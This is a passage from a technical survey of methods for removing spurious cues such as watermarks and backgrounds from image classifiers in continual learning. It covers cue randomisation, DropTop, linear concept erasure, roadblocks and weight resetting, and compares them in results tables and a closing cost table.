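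Lanzillotta and colleagues' experiments contained no shortcut cue, so they show that old classes can remain separable but not which features separate them. A new classifier could tell the old cartons from the old suitcases by their watermarks alone. To check whether the core feature has survived, an experimenter should train the new classifier on balanced groups and test it on conflicting pictures, once at the end of the first task and again after each later one. Low accuracy from the start would suggest that the network never learned the core feature well, and a later decline would suggest that the network had forgotten it. The experimenter has to set aside the pictures for training and testing the classifier before the first task begins, so that the network never trains on them.

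## Removing the cue and resetting weights

Rebalancing and reweighting leave the cue in the images. A practitioner can instead edit the cue out, suppress the features that respond to it, or reset the weights that encode reliance on it. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from single tasks, so their value in sequential training often has to be inferred.

### Deleting a cue and randomising it

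Cropping, masking and inpainting delete a cue. Cropping cuts away the part of the picture that contains it, masking covers it with a plain patch, and inpainting replaces it with a synthetic background. Randomising keeps the cue but breaks its link with the label, for example by adding watermarks to half the pictures in every class, recolouring pictures at random or swapping backgrounds between classes.

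The difference between deleting a cue and randomizing it matters most when the network already relies on the cue. Suppose the two-weight model learned a cue weight of 1.2 from stamped cartons and now starts its second task, crates against barrels. Deleting the stamps leaves that weight unchanged. If half of each class gets a blue stamp and half a red one, the stamp misleads the model on half the pictures, and training on those errors reduces the cue weight to almost zero.

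| Stamps in the second task | Final cue weight | Final core weight | Answer for a crate with a red stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (blue crates, red barrels) | 1.48 | 0.09 | Wrong |
| Deleted | 1.20 | 1.63 | Wrong |
| Randomised | 0.00 | 1.64 | Right |

Both treatments let the model learn the new shapes, but only randomising removes its earlier reliance on the cue. For a model trained from scratch, the two treatments would give the same result.

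Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested randomisation on the watermark that ImageNet-trained networks associate with cartons. Overlaying a transparent watermark on every validation picture cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then retrained the last layer of such a network on pictures with watermarks added at random. This reduced the drop from 25.4 points to 5.8 and left accuracy on ordinary pictures almost unchanged (76.4% before, 76.3% after). The network still relied partly on the watermark, since adding one raised accuracy on cartons by 14 points, compared with 30 before retraining.

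### When the edit becomes a cue

Editing the images of only some classes can replace the old cue with a new one. In their tests, Gu and Shi covered the magenta patch with a black square on the two superclasses that had it. If training images were masked this way, the black square would identify those superclasses as reliably as the patch had. Inpainting can leave blurred edges, and cropping can change the apparent size of an object. Sourget and colleagues' glaucoma networks could exploit even a slight enlargement of the visible area in one class.

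The practitioner should apply the same edit to every class, for instance by masking the corner where watermarks usually appear, whether or not a picture has one. A small classifier trained only on the edited regions should predict the class no better than chance.

Editing also requires a person or program to locate the cue. *Autoencoder based approach for the mitigation of spurious correlations* (2024) marks suspicious regions and inpaints them before object detection. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) separates objects from their backgrounds automatically. Its hardest test had four types of vehicle in four settings, such as urban and off-road. Most standard methods failed almost completely, and the only one that performed well used exact outlines of the vehicles. Automatic swapping was also effective without those outlines, and most of the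 remaining gap was due to imperfect separation of vehicle and background, according to the study.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) removes an object from a composite picture by restoring the background layer from before the object was added, which avoids having to invent what was behind it. This method doesn't work on ordinary photographs because they have no separate background layer.

### DropTop

Kim and colleagues designed DropTop for online continual learning with unlabelled cues. It assumes that shortcut features usually produce stronger responses than other features, and it suppresses the strongest ones during training but not during testing. The method works alongside a replay buffer:

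1. Enlarge the last layer's feature map to the size of the first layer's, multiply the two, and average over channels. The result is an attention map with one score for each position in the picture.
2. Set the first layer's features to zero at the κ% of positions with the highest scores. Drop further positions at random until the total reaches a fixed share γ, usually 5%.
3. Alternate between a slightly lower intensity, 0.9κ, and a slightly higher one, κ/0.9, every three training steps. After each period, record how much the loss on buffered pictures of the class has fallen.
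4. After ten records for each option, compare them with a t-test. If the difference is significant, move κ in the better direction.

Each class has its own κ. The procedure needs 60 training steps per decision, and a Split CIFAR-10 task lasts about 312 steps at 32 new pictures per step, so κ can change about five times within a task. With three of the seven methods tested, κ starts at its upper limit of 5%, so its first change can only be a decrease.

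Kim and colleagues report relative gains of up to 10.4% in accuracy and relative reductions of up to 63.2% in forgetting. The 10.4% gain was a rise in accuracy from 32.1% to 35.4%, and the 63.2% reduction was a drop in forgetting from 9.9 to 3.7 points, in a pre-trained vision transformer. With experience replay, accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 rose from 55.4% to 61.0%.

The table shows accuracy before and after adding DropTop to five replay methods, which differ mainly in how they choose or use stored pictures. Kim and colleagues trained the networks on ordinary photographs from eight of the nine ImageNet-9 classes (Split ImageNet-9), then tested them on similar photographs and on versions without backgrounds.

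| Replay method | Ordinary photographs | Background removed | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 46.1 → 48.9 | 32.8 → 35.9 | 13.3 → 13.0 |
| DER++ | 44.2 → 45.4 | 33.2 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 10.9 |
| MIR | 39.3 → 42.0 | 32.1 → 35.4 | 7.2 → 6.6 |
| GSS | 40.3 → 41.3 | 34.5 → 36.5 | 5.8 → 4.8 |
| ASER | 39.7 → 41.6 | 30.2 → 31.2 | 9.5 → 10.4 |

Kim and colleagues infer that DropTop reduces reliance on backgrounds because its relative gains are larger when backgrounds are removed. In percentage points, however, the average gain was 2.1 without backgrounds and 1.9 with them, so the accuracy gap between the two conditions hardly changed and much of the improvement looks general. An ablation supports the method better. On test pictures with the background removed or the texture changed, accuracy averaged 36.4% with DropTop and 33.6% when random features were dropped, a larger difference than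 on ordinary pictures (41.7% against 39.9%). Dropping the strongest features without adapting the rate κ already achieved 35.8%, so most of this advantage comes from choosing strong features.

The way DropTop adjusts κ could also leave a shortcut in place. If the watermark predicts the label in 95% of the buffered pictures, suppressing it may make the loss fall more slowly, and DropTop would then drop less. The method is better suited to cues that several classes share, such as a grass background behind both dogs and insects, because these no longer help to distinguish the classes in the buffer.

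### Erasing a direction in the features

When the cue has labels, a practitioner can remove it from the features with linear algebra. If h is the list of feature values for a picture and d is a direction of length 1 that predicts the cue, then

h′ = h − (d·h)d

has no component left along d. Nullspace projection repeats this for every direction that still predicts the cue. A later layer could still recover the cue from a non-linear pattern in the features.

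Choosing d is difficult when the cue correlates with the class. Suppose the only features are stamp and shape, each +1 for an ordinary carton and −1 for an ordinary suitcase, and they match in 95% of pictures. One way to find d is to subtract the average features of red-stamped pictures from those of blue-stamped ones. The difference is 2 for stamp but also 1.8 for shape, because most blue-stamped pictures show cartons. Removing this direction leaves only shape − 0.9 × stamp, which is 0.1 for an ordinary carton. Shape therefore keeps less than a tenth of its strength in 95% of the pictures, and a little noise could hide it. Estimating d from equal groups avoids this because shape then has the same average in blue-stamped and red-stamped pictures.

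*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, mentions nullspace projection as a possible way to handle several known shortcuts but does not test it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes two related approaches. One prunes neurons associated with the cue, and the other trains the features against a second classifier that predicts the cue from them.

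All of these methods need a core feature to remain after the cue is removed. Kirichenko and colleagues found one in most of their networks, but theory suggests that this may not always hold. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network whose labels follow an exclusive-or rule (true when exactly one of two inputs is on), while a simpler linear cue also predicts them. Training favours the cue in this setting, so erasing it from a network that has trained only briefly might leave very little to classify with.

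### Roadblocks

Niu, Li and colleagues, in *Roadblocks for Temporarily Disabling Shortcuts and Learning New Knowledge* (2022), force a second network to find a different rule from the first. Their method uses three networks. The blocked model has already learned the task, probably through a shortcut, and stays frozen. An autoencoder edits each picture to minimise a weighted sum of two errors:

λ₁ × (edited picture − original)² + λ₂ × (blocked model's output − equal probabilities)²

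The first term keeps the picture recognisable, and the second makes the blocked model unable to choose between the classes. An explorer model then learns the correct labels from the edited pictures. Training alternates between the autoencoder and the explorer.

On Colored MNIST, the autoencoder recolored the digits without changing their shapes. When 0.5% of the training images were counterexamples, accuracy rose from 35.2% with ordinary training to 66.6%. ReBias, which uses prior knowledge of the type of cue, reached 70.5%. On photographs of six human actions in unfamiliar surroundings, roadblocks raised accuracy from 49.9% to 69.5%. The edits to the photographs were less clean and consisted mostly of noise over the background.

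Niu and colleagues also tried directly pushing two networks' internal features apart, but this did not help because a network can represent the same colour rule in many ways.

The blocking is temporary because an easy feature may still be useful. Niu and colleagues recommend combining the features of both models when nobody knows what the test pictures will look like. To exclude a cue, they suggest keeping whichever model fits the training data better, because they assume that the cue is sometimes wrong and the core feature never is. Comparing the fits does not show which model to keep if the cue is always right in the training data.

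*MaskTune* (Asgari, Khani and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea using masks, which force an already trained model to explore other features. More recent methods, such as automatic background swapping, are somewhat less general and target a specific type of cue.

Niu and colleagues did not train on a sequence of tasks. The network from the first task could in principle serve as the blocked model for the second, but the autoencoder would then be trained to disable every feature the first network can use. For crates, those features might include the edges and box shapes learned from cartons as well as the watermark.

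### Resetting weights

Resetting changes the network instead of the data. It can mean returning some layers to random values, shrinking all the weights, or discarding the network and starting again. In the two-weight model with persistent stamps, the core weight for crates ends at 0.09 if nothing is reset, 0.23 if training starts from halved weights, and 0.40 if it starts from zero. In all three cases, however, the model still relies on the stamp, with a final cue weight between 1.2 and 1.5. A reset removes the reliance on the cue carried over from earlier training, but the network learns it again if the cue still predicts the label.

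Ash and Adams proposed "shrink and perturb" to remedy the warm-start effect. Before each new stage, the method replaces every weight w with λw plus a small random number, where λ is between 0 and 1. Shrinking makes the network less confident, so its errors produce larger gradients. In the two-weight model, shrinking alone changes no answers, so the model keeps its accuracy on old tasks, but the cue's share of the margin also stays at nine tenths.

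Other methods reset only some neurons. *AltNet* (2025), a reinforcement learning study, describes two, Continual Backprop and ReDo, which reset neurons that contribute little or have stayed inactive. This may restore general plasticity, but a neuron that detects watermarks is active and useful, so these methods would probably not reset it. Full resets include every neuron but cause a sharp drop in performance, and *AltNet* reports such drops even in an ensemble that resets one network at a time.

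Resetting a single layer is unlikely to completely remove a network's reliance on a cue. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that no single layer was responsible for shortcut learning in vision models. Earlier blocks of layers usually contributed more to encoding the cue, while later blocks contributed more to losing the core feature. This split varied with the dataset and the network's design, so a rule for which layers to reset may not work for another network.

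A theoretical argument supports using random weights to restore lost plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) constructs networks whose errors on a new task cancel out when combined with their features. Gradient descent then leaves the weights unchanged at any learning rate, even though these networks score well on several common measures of plasticity. A network with suitable random starting weights learns with high probability. The construction proves that networks stuck in this way can exist, but it does not show that ordinary training often produces them.

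Measured benefits depend on how much plasticity the network has lost. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) defines the relative gain from a reset as

G = (A_standard − A_reset) / A_standard

where A is the area under the loss curve on a later task. If a reset lowers the area from 2.0 to 1.8, the gain is 10%. In the study's controlled fine-tuning experiment, later tasks became only mildly harder to learn, which leaves little for a reset to restore. This measure would also penalise a reset that removed a useful-looking cue habit, because the untreated network would start with a low loss.

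None of these reset studies separately measures how resetting affects a cue habit. The closest evidence is the ConCon experiment by Busch and colleagues, in which joint training amounts to a full reset before the final stage, with all the old pictures still available. Judging by the shuffled control, joint training's 23-point lead on cue-free pictures probably came mostly from how the cues were arranged.

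To test a partial reset, an experimenter could apply it to two networks, one that had learned the cue in the first task and one that had seen the cue at random. If the difference in their cue dependence disappeared after the second task, the reset would have removed the learned habit of relying on the cue. An improvement in both networks would suggest that the reset had increased plasticity in general.

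### When one cue replaces another

Removing a single cue can make a network rely more on the next one. Li and colleagues showed this with UrbanCars, a dataset of composite pictures in which a network must tell urban cars from country cars. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the label in 95% of training pictures. The table gives accuracy on pictures distributed like the training data, then the drop in percentage points when one or both cues do not match the label.

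| Training | Accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The group sizes listed in *GRIT* (2025) help to explain the swap. Each class has 4,000 training pictures, 200 of them with an unusual background. Balancing the backgrounds by subsampling keeps those 200 and 200 others. The background then no longer predicts the label, but the second object still agrees with the label in 95% of both sets, so it remains as good a shortcut as before. When Li and colleagues subsampled by object instead, the drop from misleading backgrounds reached 60 points.

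Methods that infer the cue from early errors had the same difficulty. After one pass over the data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the second object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice therefore reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the second object when its first network trained for one pass, and did the reverse when that network trained for two.

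The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Randomising textures raised the watermark's benefit to the carton class from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the increase is three pictures.

Li and colleagues' remedy, the Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer on shared features for each type of edit, such as swapped backgrounds or added watermarks. Another classifier estimates which edit a test picture most resembles, and this estimate determines how much weight each layer's output gets. Separate layers avoid the need to train one layer on conflicting edits. For example, changing a picture's texture can make a watermark more conspicuous. The user must know every type of cue in advance but does not have to label individual pictures.

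Later methods improve on ordinary training with less information. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a worst-group accuracy of 71.6% on UrbanCars without group labels, compared with 28.4% for ordinary training, 75.2% for Group DRO and 76.9% for SPARE. The Last Layer Ensemble's figures imply about 91% on the pictures where both cues mislead, so knowing the types of cue still helps a lot.

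*GRIT* uses pairs of pictures that differ only in the background or only in the second object. Swapping the background changes the features more than swapping the object, so with equal numbers of each pair, the object pairs would account for only about 21% of the total squared difference. One version of *GRIT* therefore uses more object pairs. Any treatment that edits several cues at once could have the same imbalance, because the edit that changes the features most may dominate training.

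### What removal costs

A cue can carry legitimate information, so a network that ignores the sky loses useful evidence if most photographs of birds will continue to show it. On UrbanCars, using both sets of labels lowered Group DRO's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 6 points, and subsampling to equal groups lowered accuracy by more than 26 points. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how often the cue will mislead the network in use.

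The extra computation ranges from a few minutes to train a new last layer to a complete training run. DropTop raised running time from 42.6 to 49.3 minutes, or about 16%, and needed about 1% more memory. Roadblocks require an autoencoder and a second classifier.

The main drawback of resetting is forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that brief training on a few old examples can undo forgetting if the network still has the knowledge. This could help after resetting only the last layer, because the old features stay in place. After a full reset, the network has to relearn everything from stored data. GDumb, which does this with a small buffer, remained inaccurate and heavily biased on Split CIFAR-100S.

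Methods that need no cue labels rely on assumptions instead. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) notes that these methods' success depends on how well the inferred bias matches what the network tends to learn, and that the signals they use may reflect difficult or noisy examples.

| Intervention | What it needs to know | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing data or buffer by group | A cue label for every training picture | Labelling and stored pictures | Few counterexamples, or many cues |
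| Filling the buffer by loss | Early losses, no cue labels | Stored pictures, including wrong labels | No counterexamples, or noisy data |
| Group DRO | A cue label for every training picture | Lower average accuracy, and tuning | The network fits every example, or another cue has no labels |
| Weights inferred from errors | Often a small validation set with cue labels | A second network | The cue is not the easier feature, or there are several cues |
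| Retraining the last layer | A small balanced set | Minutes of training | The features lack the core feature or mix it with the cue |
| Deleting the cue from pictures | Where the cue is | Editing, and lost content | An inherited habit survives, or the edit becomes a cue |
| Randomising the cue | The type of cue and how to edit it | Editing, and lost legitimate information | The cue is hard to edit, or another cue remains |
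| Last Layer Ensemble | Every type of cue | One edit and one last layer per cue | A cue is missing from the list |
| DropTop | No cue labels | A replay buffer and about 16% more time | The cue is weak, or the core feature is strong |
| Linear concept erasure | Cue labels, preferably in equal groups | Lost class information | The cue leaves non-linear traces |
| Roadblocks | No cue labels | An autoencoder and a second classifier | The edits destroy the core feature |
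| Resetting neurons or layers | Which parts to reset | Some forgetting and retraining | Cue features survive elsewhere, or the network relearns them |
| Shrink and perturb | How far to shrink, and how much noise to add | Tuning and possible forgetting | The cue keeps its share of the margin |
| Retraining from scratch | Nothing about the cue | All the old data and a full training run | The stored data are still biased |
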